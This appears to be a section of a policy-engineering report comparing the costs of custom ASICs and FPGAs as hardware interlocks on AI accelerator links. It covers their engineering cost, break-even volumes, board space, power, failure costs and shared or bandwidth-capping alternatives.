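VBsemi's *Cost Allocation in Semiconductor Chip Production* (2022) repeats figures from Marvell executives for the cost of designing a chip: $42.8 million at 28 nm, $249 million at 7 nm, $449 million at 5 nm and $581 million at 3 nm. SemiAnalysis argued in 2022 that widely circulated averages like these were far too high. It had worked with start-ups that spent $50 million to $75 million on 7 nm chips, including software, design and the first production run.

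Differences in complexity probably explain much of the gap. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for large chips, divides one-off cost into three parts. Layout and system testing costs grow with the area of the whole chip, block design costs grow with the area of each separately designed block, and mask and licence costs are the same whatever the chip's size. A large processor can contain dozens of different blocks, but much of an interlock consists of identical encryption engines and lanes, so one design serves many copies.

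The table below gives the estimated one-off cost, in millions of dollars, of a 7 nm host-link chip and its board. It uses the same rate of $300,000 per person-year as the FPGA estimate.

| Work | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee-processor block | 3.0 | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| Rest of the chip, and whole-chip verification | 3.0 | 9.0 | 24.0 |
| Physical layout | 2.4 | 6.0 | 15.0 |
| Licensed SerDes and PCIe blocks | 2.0 | 6.0 | 20.0 |
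| Design software | 1.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| Masks | 8.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| Prototype runs and test equipment | 1.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| Firmware and host software | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Board design | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Outside review and certification | 0.5 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| **Total** | **21.8** | **49.9** | **114.8** |

The first row comes from Petrie and Aarne's estimate, and the mask prices above support the low and middle figures in the sixth row. The other figures are assumptions. The middle total is at the bottom of SemiAnalysis' range for start-ups, which seems reasonable for a smaller chip without a large software library.

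Verification and validation are the largest single cost of a chip project, according to SemiAnalysis. In the middle column, whole-chip verification and the rest of the chip take 30 person-years, the guarantee-processor block takes another 25, and layout takes another 20.

The licensed blocks are the hardest cost to estimate because suppliers normally negotiate prices in private. Buying the blocks is still likely to be cheaper than designing them. SerDes lanes are analogue circuits, which Graening and colleagues describe as the most labour-intensive kind to design, and a new team could easily spend years on them.

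The cost in the mask row could rise or fall as manufacturing changes. Some chips needed more than 100 masks before factories adopted extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light around the 7 nm generation, according to an industry expert in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*. EUV can print in one step what older equipment prints in two or three, so a factory without EUV, as in China, would need more masks for the same chip.

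For prototypes, several developers can share one set of masks. A mask can print at most about 858 mm² at once, and a 50 mm² chip takes up about 6% of that area. If the developers split the cost by area, the chip's share of a $10 million set would be about $600,000. Each wafer would contain far fewer copies of the chip than with a dedicated set, so sharing suits a test run better than full production.

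Certification under FIPS 140-3, the current U.S. standard for cryptographic hardware, involves testing by an approved laboratory and a government review. A limited search found no current total for the fees, so the certification row is a rough allowance. It assumes most of the expense is the developer's own work to prepare evidence and fix problems. A certificate covers a specific version of a product, so changing the chip could mean paying for more tests.

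A treaty device might need two such reviews, because each side would probably want its own. The scans of randomly chosen chips would still be necessary, since certification does not show that every manufactured chip matches its published design.

### What the flexHEG estimate covers

Petrie and Aarne divide their $10 million to $100 million flexHEG programme into four projects and give separate estimates of the labour.

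| Project | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 |
| Review of existing processors | 2–4 |
| Open guarantee-processor block | 10–40 |
| Method for recording and checking the accelerator's work | About 24 |
| Automated checks against the rules | 4 for basic rules, 10 or more for advanced ones |

A project combining the review and the processor block would take 42 to 82 person-years with basic rules alone. Advanced rules would add ten, raising the upper figure to 92. At $300,000 per person-year, the labour would cost $13 million to $28 million, so the top of Petrie and Aarne's range leaves considerable room for hardware, testing and mistakes.

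But the 10 to 40 person-years cover a reusable block that another company could add to its network card or accelerator. Petrie and Aarne want the developer to manufacture and test the block, but they don't itemise the lanes, production mask set or board that a separate device would need. They also leave the work of integrating the block to the host company's engineers. In the middle case above, the guarantee-processor block accounts for only 15% of the one-off cost of a finished device.

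The block's requirements could also affect the choice of process. Petrie and Aarne want enough permanent memory to store months of logs, and protected permanent memory to detect changes to them. Advanced processes generally lack built-in flash memory, so the developer would probably need a separate flash chip and would have to protect its contents. They also require two or more processor cores to run the same instructions, which takes extra silicon but adds little cost at the prices above.

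### Open designs and closed links

The developer could start from an existing design. Petrie and Aarne suggest OpenTitan, an open-source design for a root-of-trust chip, and also list Caliptra, an open root of trust for data-centre chips. The company zeroRISC has worked on making OpenTitan's start-up checks resistant to quantum computers, which Petrie and Aarne also list.

Neither design provides AES-GCM at 800 Gb/s, fast lanes or a circuit for rechecking the accelerator's calculations. If reuse cut the 25 person-years in the middle case by a third, the developer would save $2.5 million, or 5% of the total cost. Auditors may benefit more, because they could start from a design that other people have already studied.

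Licensed SerDes blocks can leave a closed area in an otherwise open chip, because the supplier may provide only a finished layout and forbid the developer to publish it. The developer could reduce the risk by encrypting data before they reach the outer lanes, so that a hidden circuit there would have access only to encrypted data. But the inner lanes, on the accelerator's side, must carry unencrypted data, and a hidden circuit there could alter the data the processor receives.

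NVLink is Nvidia's own technology, which adds a commercial obstacle. A limited search found no published price for access to its specifications. The cost could range from nothing, if a government made Nvidia's cooperation a condition of sale, to more than the rest of the project.

### The break-even volume

A custom chip becomes cheaper once the savings on each device have paid for the extra engineering:

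break-even volume = extra one-off cost ÷ saving per device

For example, if the custom chip cost $50 million more to develop and saved $1,000 per device, the break-even volume would be 50,000 devices. The estimates for the host link suggest a larger saving per device. In the table, the extra development cost is the custom chip's engineering cost minus the FPGA's, and the saving per device is the FPGA's price minus the custom chip's manufacturing cost. The costs of the device's other parts cancel out.

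| Case | Extra one-off cost | Saving per device | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most favourable to a custom chip | $17.2 million | $9,989 | 1,700 |
| Middle | $37.5 million | $4,961 | 7,600 |
| Least favourable | $89.0 million | $1,883 | 47,000 |

These cases assume that if engineering costs are low for one route, they are also low for the other. Combining the highest engineering estimate for the custom chip with the lowest for the FPGA raises the break-even volume to 59,000 devices. The FPGA's price has an even larger effect. At $2,000 per FPGA and the middle engineering costs, the break-even volume is about 19,000. Since large buyers probably pay well below the list price, the break-even volume is most likely between 8,000 and 20,000 devices.

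The saving is the FPGA's selling price minus the custom chip's manufacturing cost, but using a selling price for both would barely change the break-even volume. If another company made the custom chip and sold it at a 70% gross margin, the middle chip would cost $130 instead of $39, and the break-even volume would rise by about 140 devices.

The next table gives the full cost per device in the middle case, including engineering.

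| Devices made | Custom chip | FPGA |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $50,600 | $18,100 |
| 10,000 | $5,700 | $6,900 |
| 100,000 | $1,200 | $5,800 |
| 1,000,000 | $750 | $5,700 |

At 100,000 devices, the custom chip would be cheaper even if FPGAs were discounted to $2,000 each. A device with an FPGA would then cost about $2,800, more than twice as much as one with a custom chip.

An agreement that covered most new accelerators would easily exceed these volumes. In its cost model for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell accelerator, Epoch AI assumes total shipments of 4.5 to 5.0 million Blackwell units. With one device per unit, 47,000 devices would cover about 1% of them.

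The developer would also need factory capacity, and Sims reports that TSMC is struggling to meet demand. Making one 100 mm² security chip for each of 4.5 million accelerators would take about 7,800 wafers. The same formula, with Epoch AI's central yield of 60%, gives about 234,000 wafers for the accelerator dies. The security chips would therefore need about 3% as many wafers as the accelerators, and could use a process in less demand if it supported their lanes.

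The break-even volume is similar for the network port. A custom chip with 200 Gb/s lanes would need a newer process, which might add $15 million to the one-off cost. But in the middle case it would replace a $7,500 FPGA and about $500 of converters, and break even at around 6,600 devices.

For the scale-up links, the FPGAs alone would cost at least $12,000 per Blackwell accelerator. Even a custom chip that cost $200 million more to develop and $250 to make would break even at about 17,000 devices. This assumes Nvidia allows the chip to connect.

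### New links, faults and delays

A custom chip may be useful for only one or two generations of accelerators because link speeds increase. PCIe doubled in speed between Hopper and Blackwell, and Rubin has twice the network speed of a single 800 Gb/s port. The developer could reuse the rules and most of the software, but would need new lanes, layout and masks. If each redesign cost 70% of the first design and an FPGA redesign cost $4 million, the developer would have to sell another 6,200 devices for each new generation to justify a custom chip. The total over three generations would be about 20,000 devices.

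An FPGA avoids only part of this expense, since reconfiguring it cannot make its lanes faster. The developer would have to wait for an FPGA that supports the new link, buy it and redesign the board. Custom chips also stay useful for longer because newer versions of PCIe can run at older speeds. A PCIe 6.0 interlock could therefore work with a PCIe 5.0 accelerator, and the developer could count units for both generations towards the break-even volume.

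Fixing a fault found after manufacture adds both cost and delay. Each revision of a chip needs some new masks, another run through the factory and new packaging, which together take a few months, according to SemiAnalysis. Intel needed six revisions before shipping its Ice Lake server chip, and by mid-2022 it had made 12 versions of the next one, Sapphire Rapids, without finishing validation. Those chips are far more complicated than an interlock, and SemiAnalysis considers Intel much slower at this than AMD or Nvidia, but a new team could still need at least one revision.

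If a revision costs $5 million for masks and wafers and $4 million for 40 engineers working four months, it would raise the middle break-even volume by about 1,800 devices. Five revisions would raise it by about 9,100.

The developer might also discover the fault after installing 100,000 devices. Replacing them all would cost $70 million in parts, plus the cost of the revision, for a total of about $790 per device. This would raise the cost of the custom-chip device to about $2,000, still less than the FPGA device even with $2,000 FPGAs. Labour and lost computing time would add to this cost. More seriously for an agreement, the faulty devices might offer little protection for months, whereas a new configuration file might repair an FPGA within days.

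The strongest argument for an FPGA is how soon it could be ready. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. They think a third-party system could be deployed in two to four years if it is easy to integrate with existing servers. Ansari relays an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop computation meters built into accelerators. If a custom interlock took as long and work began in late 2026, it would be ready between spring 2028 and late 2030. A finished product can come long after working samples. Intel first powered on Ice Lake in December 2018 and launched it in April 2021.

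A pilot with FPGAs would not waste much money. At 10,000 devices, the FPGA version costs about $12 million more than the custom chip in the middle case, but the parties could start earlier and find errors while they are still easy to correct. The developer could then reuse much of the tested logic in a custom chip, so some of the engineering money would pay for work that both versions need.

### Middle routes

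A structured ASIC starts from a chip whose maker has already designed most of its layers. The developer customises only the last few, mainly the wiring, so it pays for fewer masks and less layout work. The chip is usually larger and slower than a full custom design, but smaller and cheaper per unit than an FPGA.

If a structured ASIC cost $20 million to develop and $750 per chip, it would become cheaper than the FPGA at about 1,800 devices, and a full custom chip would become cheaper than the structured ASIC at about 42,000. These prices are only illustrative, but they show why a structured ASIC is worth getting a quote for in a medium-sized deployment. However, the maker has already chosen the lanes on the base chip, so the developer needs one with at least 32 suitable lanes for the host link, and may not find one with 200 Gb/s network lanes.

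Another option is a custom chip with a small reprogrammable area. The lanes and encryption engines would be fixed, but the circuits that read packets and apply the rules could be reprogrammed. The packet filter in ccAI, the FPGA prototype from section 4, used 11,300 of the controller's 218,600 lookup tables. Scaled to 800 Gb/s, it would need about 35,000 tables. If those took up 10 mm² in a 7 nm process, they would add about $2 to each chip, plus the cost of licensing and testing the reprogrammable circuits.

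This would let the developer fix mistakes in the filter or adapt it to new packet formats. It would not be enough to replace AES-GCM at full speed, because encryption takes far more logic than the filter. It would also bring back the FPGA's vulnerability to attacks on its signature check.

The developer could also put the lanes and the guarantee processor on separate small dies, or chiplets, in one package. A new link generation would require a new lane chiplet but could keep the processor. Graening and colleagues note that reusing chiplets can spread engineering costs over more units, though the packaging costs more. The split would also help auditors, because the licensed lane circuits would be on one die and the open design on another. The connection between the dies would need its own protection, because an attacker who opened the package could otherwise tamper with the data passing between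 them.

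## How much board space and power would it need?

A custom chip on the host link would draw about 20 W and take up less board space than a playing card. An FPGA would draw roughly 40 to 60 W and fill most of a plug-in card. Both would use little power compared with the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne put the heat from Nvidia's B200 at up to 1,200 W. The scale-up links are much more demanding, and in the newest racks the main difficulty is finding a place for the device.

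### Packages and cards

The table compares bare chips, measured by their packages, with finished cards. A dash means no figure is given here.

| Device | Dimensions | Area | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe 5.0 retimer, Astera | 22.8 × 8.9 mm package | 2 cm² | – |
| PCIe 6.0 retimer, Astera | Same standard footprint | 2 cm² | 11 W typical |
| Encrypting Ethernet chip, Microchip, 32 lanes | 23 × 30 mm package | 7 cm² | – |
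| The same, 48 lanes | 33 × 33 mm package | 11 cm² | – |
| ConnectX-8, PCIe card | 68.5 × 168.4 mm card | 115 cm² | 75 W from the slot |
| ConnectX-8, OCP 3.0 card | 115 × 76 mm card | 87 cm² | – |
| BlueField-3 DPU | 111.15 × 167.65 mm card | 186 cm² | 150 W maximum |

DigiKey lists the package size of the PCIe 5.0 retimer. Astera Labs' *Gold Standard PCIe Retimer Portfolio* describes the PCIe 6.0 model as an upgrade that uses industry-standard footprints, and Converge Digest's *Astera Labs intros low-power PCIe 6.x/CXL 3.x* (2024) gives that model's power as 11 W for 16 lanes. The card sizes and the 150 W figure come from Nvidia's manuals. The 150 W is for the DPU Controller, a BlueField-3 model with the same board size as the B3220.

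Microchip's META-DX2+ Ethernet chip is the closest comparison for a custom network-port interlock. It carries 1.6 Tb/s, enough for two 800 Gb/s ports, and Microchip advertises encryption at line rate. Gazettabyte, a news site on optical networking, reports that the model with encryption engines has the same 23 × 30 mm package as the model that only resends signals, and that both fit the same board design. Going from 32 lanes to 48 makes the package 58% larger, so the number of lanes affects the chip's footprint more than encryption does.

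A root of trust does not have to take up extra board space either. Microchip's *XpressConnect PCIe Gen 6 and CXL Retimer Family* lists a 32-lane retimer with secure boot and the Caliptra root-of-trust design in the standard 22.8 × 8.9 mm package.

A limited search found no package size or power rating for the Agilex 7 FPGAs priced in section 4. The estimates below assume a package of 45 × 55 mm, or about 25 cm².

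### Why the footprint exceeds the package

A security processor needs more supporting parts than a retimer, which needs few. According to Astera Labs' *Aries PCIe®/CXL® Smart DSP Retimer Portfolio Brief* (2025), the capacitors for the retimer's signal lines are inside the package, and a small flash chip supplies the firmware.

- **Power conversion.** Servers supply these cards at 12 V, but logic runs at under 1 V. An FPGA that draws 40 W at 0.8 V needs 50 amps, so the regulators and their coils have to sit close to it.
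- **Memory.** Nvidia's BlueField-3 B3220 has 20 memory chips for its 32 GB, and the 16 GB models have 10. An interlock with a few gigabytes would need only a few chips.
- **Connectors.** An interlock needs one on each side.
- **Keep-out areas.** Designers leave clear space around large packages for repair tools, around mounting holes, and between fast signal lines that would otherwise disturb one another.
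- **Heat sink.** The one on the B3220 measures 139.6 × 92.7 mm, or 69% of the board's area.

Cooling also adds height. The BlueField-3 B3240 has the same board dimensions as the B3220 and ports that are twice as fast, but its heat sink is 29.3 mm high instead of 10.2 mm, so the card occupies two slots. Nvidia makes a single-slot version, but only for servers that draw cold air over the card.

The next table assumes that a custom-chip device takes four to five times the area of the chip's package. For the host link and network port, the package is between the retimer's and the 32-lane Ethernet chip's in size. For NVLink, it is 16 cm², scaled up from the 48-lane chip. Each FPGA takes 90 to 190 cm², the sizes of the smallest and largest cards above. A network-port device that sits in the cable also needs two sockets, assumed to take 25 cm² each.

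| Link | ASIC | FPGA |
|---|---|---|
| Host link | 8–35 cm² | 90–190 cm² |
| 800 Gb/s port, device in the cable | 60–85 cm² | 140–240 cm² |
| NVLink, Blackwell | 65–80 cm² | 540–2,300 cm² (6 to 12 FPGAs) |

### Estimating the power

The device uses power for the lanes and the encryption, plus a fixed amount for everything else. Engineers measure the first two in picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit. One picojoule per bit is one watt for every terabit per second.

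The retimer gives a good estimate of the lanes' power use. It uses 11 W to receive and resend 2.048 Tb/s, counting both directions, which is 5.4 pJ per bit. This figure includes the retimer's control logic, so it may slightly overstate what the lanes use. TechRadar's *Obscure $10 billion chip firm you never heard of finally delivers crucial* reports that a visitor from the hardware site ServeTheHome saw the chip running at full speed on 10 to 11 W.

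Petrie and Aarne's flexHEG work estimates that encrypting NVLink on an H100 uses about 3% of the chip's energy. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 W, so that is 21 W for 7.2 Tb/s, or about 3 pJ per bit. We take this as an upper bound for encryption because purpose-built circuits should use less. The other values in the table are assumptions, listed in the order low, middle and high.

| Input | ASIC | FPGA |
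|---|---|---|
| Lanes (pJ per bit) | 4 / 5.4 / 8 | 5.4 / 8 / 12 |
| Encryption (pJ per bit) | 0.5 / 1 / 3 | 5 / 10 / 20 |
| Fixed power (W) | 2 / 5 / 10 | 10 / 20 / 40 |

Fixed power covers the processor cores, memory, packet parsing and leakage (the current transistors draw even when not switching). An FPGA's fixed power is higher because its unused logic and wiring also leak. The regulators lose another 10% of the power entering the board as heat.

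The full calculation for a custom chip on PCIe 6.0, using the middle values, is:

- **Traffic:** 1.024 Tb/s × 2 directions = 2.048 Tb/s
- **Lanes:** 2.048 × 5.4 = 11.1 W
- **Encryption:** 2.048 × 1 = 2.0 W
- **Fixed power:** 5 W
- **Total at the board's input:** 18.1 ÷ 0.9 = 20 W

The same method gives the other figures below, with the range in brackets. The last column is the middle value divided by the accelerator's power rating, which is 700 W for Hopper (PCIe 5.0 and the first NVLink row) and 1,200 W for Blackwell.

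| Link | ASIC | FPGA | Share of accelerator's power (ASIC / FPGA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe 5.0 | 13 W (7–24) | 43 W (23–81) | 1.8% / 6.1% |
| PCIe 6.0 | 20 W (12–36) | 63 W (35–117) | 1.7% / 5.3% |
| 800 Gb/s port | 17 W (10–31) | 54 W (30–101) | 1.4% / 4.5% |
| NVLink, Hopper | 57 W (38–99) | 240 W (120–520) | 8.1% / 35% |
| NVLink, Blackwell | 108 W (74–187) | 490 W (230–1,050) | 9.0% / 41% |

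NVLink on Rubin carries twice as much data as on Blackwell, so a custom chip there would draw about 210 W.

These figures are well above the flexHEG estimate for the same links. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting PCIe traffic takes 0.5% of an H100's power, or 3.5 W, and that a separate custom chip would use nearly four times as much. Most of the extra power goes to receiving and resending the signals.

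The network-port figure could be too low. Nvidia states that a ConnectX-8 card typically needs 75 W from its slot, more than four times the ASIC estimate. That 75 W is the power the slot should be able to supply, not the card's measured draw, and the card has a PCIe interface and many functions that an interlock in the cable would lack. Still, a developer should allow for something closer to 75 W until there is a working chip to measure.

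Optical modules could add to the power draw. A ConnectX-8 can supply at most 17 W to the module in its port, according to Lenovo Press. An interlock connected to the server by a copper cable could reuse the existing module, adding no module power. With optical connections on both sides, it would need two more modules, which could draw up to 34 W in total.

Rechecking the accelerator's work would also take extra power. The flexHEG target is a checker that matches one block of a Blackwell chip. Petrie and Aarne count 192 blocks, so one block's share of the chip's 1,200 W is about 6 W, including memory and links. With the count of 160 used in section 2, it would be 7.5 W. The same checker made in an older process might draw 10 to 20 W, which could double the power of a custom chip on the host link. The slower checker that appears sufficient for large training runs would avoid most of this extra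 power.

### Fitting it into an air-cooled server

In a typical air-cooled server, eight accelerators sit on a shared board and connect to each other over NVLink. Their PCIe connections lead to a second board, which holds the PCIe switches, network cards and some slots.

A card plugged into a spare slot does not sit between an accelerator and the host, because the slot is the end of its own PCIe connection. To make the card an interlock, someone would have to reroute the accelerator's connection through it, probably with cables.

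The place where servers already use retimers is more promising. Electronic Design reports that Astera's retimers are used with Nvidia's H100 and AMD's MI300X, so some servers already have an extra chip in series on the host link. A custom interlock could take that chip's place if the board had room for the interlock's other parts and could remove 13 to 20 W of heat. For accelerators sold as PCIe cards, the interlock could go on a riser, a small board between the slot and the card, as Microchip shows for its retimer. An FPGA is too large for either position and would need its own card.

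The total heat is manageable. Eight FPGA interlocks on PCIe 5.0 would add about 340 W to a server whose H100s draw up to 5,600 W, and eight custom chips would add about 100 W. But the fans must cool each device where it sits, often with air that the accelerators have already warmed.

The existing card slot is the obvious place for the network port's security processor, but a standard card does not work in every server with a standard slot. Lenovo's November 2025 compatibility list approves the ConnectX-8 for only five models, none of them in the GPU-rich category. In servers with PCIe 5.0, the card also needs a cable to a second 16-lane connection. The air-cooled version supports only copper cables, while the water-cooled version can also use optical modules. A new security card would face similar restrictions, and its developer would have to test it in each server model.

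### Fitting it into an NVL72 tray

Adding an interlock to Nvidia's NVL72 racks is harder. Each liquid-cooled tray holds four accelerators, and their NVLink connections run through the board to a backplane of copper cables at the rear. The connections between the accelerators and their host processors stay on the board. Neither path has a card or plug that a developer could replace with an interlock.

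An interlock on NVLink would have to go between the accelerator and the backplane connector. Four custom chips would add about 430 W and need 260 to 320 cm² of board space, so Nvidia would have to redesign the tray. Four sets of FPGAs would not be feasible, because they would add almost 2,000 W and need up to 9,200 cm².

Petrie and Aarne note that each tray has eight slots for PCIe drives, some of which may be empty. A device in one of them could use the host's PCIe connections to read the accelerators' memory. But it would not sit on:

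- the NVLink connections between accelerators,
- the direct link between an accelerator and its host processor, or
- the network port to the rest of the cluster.

It could therefore monitor the accelerators but could not block or encrypt their traffic. Nvidia's confidential-computing mode, which protects data from the server's owner, also stops outside devices from reading the memory. Petrie and Aarne think Nvidia might have to change this. The slot also limits power. Server drives of this size usually draw no more than about 25 W, which might be enough for a small custom chip but not for the kind of FPGA estimated here.

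Cooling is difficult even for a device that fits. In a liquid-cooled tray, metal plates cool the hottest chips, and little air moves over the rest. For a ConnectX-8 in a system with little or no airflow, Nvidia makes the customer responsible for cooling the other parts of the board and warns that the cooler may exceed the standard size of a PCIe card. Adding fans would be a poor solution because air-cooled trays are taller, so fewer would fit in a rack and the cables between them would have to be longer.

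The network port is again the easiest position, because the network chips are on separate boards. Nvidia sells two ConnectX-8 chips on a mezzanine board, which mounts flat above another board. A security processor of the same shape could use the same power supply and cold plate.

### Electricity and data-centre capacity

A device that draws 75 W for five years uses 3,285 kWh. If cooling and other overheads add 20% and electricity costs $0.08 per kWh, the total is:

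3,285 × 1.2 × $0.08 = $315

That is $4.20 per watt. The calculation assumes constant power, which is reasonable because fast links transmit even when there is no data, to keep the two ends synchronised. A limited search found no current, sourced figures for the electricity price or the overhead, so both are assumptions. At $0.05 per kilowatt-hour and 10% overhead, electricity would cost $2.40 per watt, and at $0.12 and 40% it would cost $7.40.

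Each watt also takes up part of a data centre's power and cooling capacity. If the building and its equipment cost $12 per watt, last 15 years and have to earn investors 10% a year, capacity would cost $1.58 per watt each year, or about $8 over five years. The 75 W device would then need about $600 of capacity over five years, nearly twice the cost of its electricity. Electricity could cost more than capacity where its price is high. At $10 per watt, 20 years and a 5% return, capacity would cost only $4 per watt over five years.

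Operators also have to reserve capacity for the highest power a device might draw, while they pay for the electricity it actually uses. An FPGA that averaged 43 W but needed an allowance of 81 W would take up about $650 worth of capacity instead of $340.

| Device, middle case | Power | Electricity, five years | Capacity, five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIC, PCIe 6.0 | 20 W | $80 | $160 |
| FPGA, PCIe 5.0 | 43 W | $180 | $340 |
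| FPGA, PCIe 6.0 | 63 W | $260 | $500 |
| ASIC, 800 Gb/s port | 17 W | $70 | $140 |
| FPGA, 800 Gb/s port | 54 W | $230 | $430 |
| ASIC, NVLink on Blackwell | 108 W | $450 | $860 |
| FPGA, NVLink on Blackwell | 490 W | $2,100 | $3,900 |

Over five years, power for the custom chip on the host link costs about $240, six times as much as making the chip. Power for the FPGA on PCIe 5.0 costs about $520, or 9% of the middle parts cost. The lower power cost favors the custom chip, but the saving is small compared with the difference in chip prices.

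Power capacity is worth more when a site cannot get any more of it, because security processors then use power that could have run accelerators. Suppose an accelerator, with its share of the server and network, uses 2,000 W and would earn its owner $40,000 more than it costs to buy and run. Each watt would then be worth $20, and the 20 W chip would cost its owner $400 in lost profit.

### What failures cost

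An interlock sits in series on a link, so the link stops working if the interlock fails. Some network equipment has a bypass that connects the two sides directly after a fault. An interlock cannot have one, because an owner could trigger it to escape the rules.

Large operators have accepted this kind of risk before. *A Cloud-Scale Acceleration Architecture*, a 2016 paper on Microsoft's data centres, describes servers that send all their network traffic through an FPGA. Because each server still connects to an ordinary network switch, a failed FPGA does not affect neighbouring servers.

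A limited search found no published failure rate for comparable cards. At an assumed 0.5% a year, 2.5% of devices would fail within five years. Replacing them would cost about $140 per accelerator for the FPGA device on the host link and $18 for the custom chip, plus labour.

Interrupted work could cost far more. In a large training run, the accelerators work in step, so one failure can halt all of them until the operator restarts the run from its last saved state. The share of time lost is:

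devices × yearly failure rate × hours lost per failure ÷ 8,760

A cluster of 100,000 devices would have 500 failures a year. If each failure stopped the cluster for half an hour, it would lose 250 hours a year, or 2.9% of its time. For a $40,000 accelerator, that lost time is worth about $1,140 over its life, more than the custom chip's parts and power together. With 10,000 devices, the loss would be about $110 per accelerator. If each restart took five minutes instead of half an hour, the loss in the larger cluster would fall to $190 per accelerator.

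The same formula rules out FPGAs for NVLink on Blackwell. If each accelerator had nine FPGAs, each failing at the same rate, the larger cluster would lose about a quarter of its time.

A sealed enclosure would make repairs more expensive. Petrie and Aarne would prefer one that nobody could open once it is closed. With such an enclosure, a failed interlock could put a working accelerator out of use. If that happened to 2.5% of accelerators, on average halfway through their lives, it would cost about $500 per installed accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators in each enclosure so that it can keep working after a few failures. This is easier in an NVL72, where every accelerator connects through central switches, than in Google's TPU grids, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

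## Can accelerators share a processor, or can it replace a part already in the server?

A monitoring device shared by a whole data centre could cost about $4 per accelerator in hardware, based on estimates in Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026). The cost is low because little traffic crosses the edge of a data centre. Closer to the accelerators, a shared device needs more capacity as it handles more traffic, which removes much of the saving. A developer can also save money by using the device in place of a part the server needs anyway, or by giving the device less to do. Each approach has a drawback, usually losing the ability to inspect or block what accelerators send to one another.

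### Dividing the cost

Eight accelerators usually have eight network ports, so a device shared among them would need eight times as many lanes and encryption engines as the custom-chip device in section 5. That device has about $700 of parts, which would come to $88 per accelerator only if a device of the same size could serve all eight.

Suppose $400 of the $700 pays for parts that each device needs only once, such as the processor that runs the rules, its memory and the basic board. The other $300 pays for parts that grow with traffic. For n accelerators, the parts cost per accelerator is then:

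$400 ÷ n + $300

| Accelerators per device | Device stays the same size | Device grows with traffic | Network traffic it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $700 | $700 | None |
| 4 (NVL72 tray) | $175 | $400 | Within the tray |
| 8 (air-cooled server) | $88 | $350 | Within the server |
| 72 (NVL72 rack) | $10 | $306 | Within the rack |

The split between $400 and $300 is a guess, but any split gives the same pattern, because sharing reduces only the fixed part of the cost. With 72 accelerators, the saving is 99% if the device stays the same size and 56% if it grows.

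Products on sale show the same limit. Techstrong TV's *Interface Masters Smart Switch Delivers 11.2tbps Switching and Routing* describes a switch for government security with 28 ports of 400 Gb/s. Its two DPUs can closely inspect only 1.6 Tb/s, a seventh of the total, so inspecting everything would take 14 DPUs. AMD suggests either putting a Pensando Salina DPU on each server's network connection or pooling several in an appliance that serves a group of servers. It recommends pooling where speed matters less or only some of the traffic needs security checks.

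Sharing one device across a server or NVL72 rack loses little visibility, because the accelerators inside normally exchange data over NVLink, which devices on the network ports miss anyway. A device for the whole rack would therefore miss little more than 72 separate ones. Sharing a device across several racks loses more, because the network traffic between those racks no longer passes through it. Cankaya points out that Google's TPU pods can contain more than 9,000 accelerators, so an entire frontier training run could take place inside one pod.

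Sharing does not reduce the engineering cost per accelerator, because the same budget is still spread over the same number of accelerators. But it can change which chip is cheaper. With one device per 72 accelerators, a deployment of 100,000 accelerators needs about 1,400 devices, well below the network port's break-even volume of 6,600 devices. In the middle case, an FPGA would cost about $240 per accelerator, half of it for engineering, and a custom chip about $660, nearly all of it for engineering. Both figures assume one 800 Gb/s port is enough for the rack.

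Fewer devices also mean fewer failures. With 100,000 devices, failures would cost a synchronised cluster an estimated $1,140 or so per accelerator in lost time (Section 6). With 1,400 equally reliable devices, the loss would be about $16. The saving would be smaller if each device had to be larger to handle more traffic, because it would have more parts that could fail.

### Capping the traffic instead of inspecting it

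One small device can serve a whole rack if the rack needs to send little data. This is true of inference (running a finished model to answer requests) but not of large-scale training, where copies of the model on different servers have to exchange corrections after every step. A device that limits bandwidth at the edge of a group can therefore allow inference while making large training runs very slow, without encrypting the traffic or reading its contents.

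In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested their proposed limit of 1 MB/s on traffic between servers, using two servers with two A100 accelerators each. Training sent 2 to 3 GB/s between the servers, while text inference sent about 10 KB/s. Image generation came closest to the limit, with peaks of about 700 KB/s.

They also tried to evade the limit with DiLoCo, a training method in which each server works alone for hundreds of steps before exchanging corrections. This cut the data sent between the servers from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the exchanges still appeared as spikes of 150 to 200 MB/s. Sending 10 TB at 2 GB/s would take about 83 minutes, while sending 100 GB at 1 MB/s would take about 28 hours. A hard limit of 1 MB/s would therefore have slowed this form of evasion about 20-fold, compared with 2,000-fold for ordinary training.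 Less frequent exchanges would reduce the slowdown further, if the model still learned well.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin used software on the servers themselves, and acknowledge that an owner could easily fake the readings. Readings from a separate device would be harder to fake. They report that the engineering company Amodo prototyped such a device in 2026, using DPUs to limit bandwidth for each tray of a server rack. A limited search found no published account of its hardware, results or cost. If each tray of four accelerators needed its own BlueField-3, the DPU would cost about $880 to $1,710 per accelerator at the reseller prices in section 3. A tray that already had a suitable DPU would need only new software, but the parties would then have to trust the DPU's maker.

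Limiting traffic for a whole rack would cost much less. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a company design brief, proposes one traffic limiter for each pod of 72 accelerators, set at 1 Gb/s in each direction. That is at least twice what the company thinks the heaviest inference would need, but far below the 57,600 Gb/s that 72 network ports could carry. Even a $2,080 ConnectX-8, which is much faster than necessary, would come to $29 per accelerator. Lucid Computing suggests that each side could install its own device, with the two connected in series, which would double the cost to $58.

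The design also sends each inference request to a randomly chosen pod, so that pods cannot easily pass training data to one another. Lucid Computing estimates that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would take at least 350 times as many accelerators or 350 times as long. The estimate comes from an AI-generated analysis, and nobody has built the system or tried to defeat it. The penalty is inversely proportional to the limit, so raising the limit to 10 Gb/s would reduce the penalty to 35 times.

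The design shifts some of the cost to the owner. Pods could only answer requests, so web searches, code execution and other tools would have to run elsewhere. Lucid Computing calls this the most burdensome requirement for model developers.

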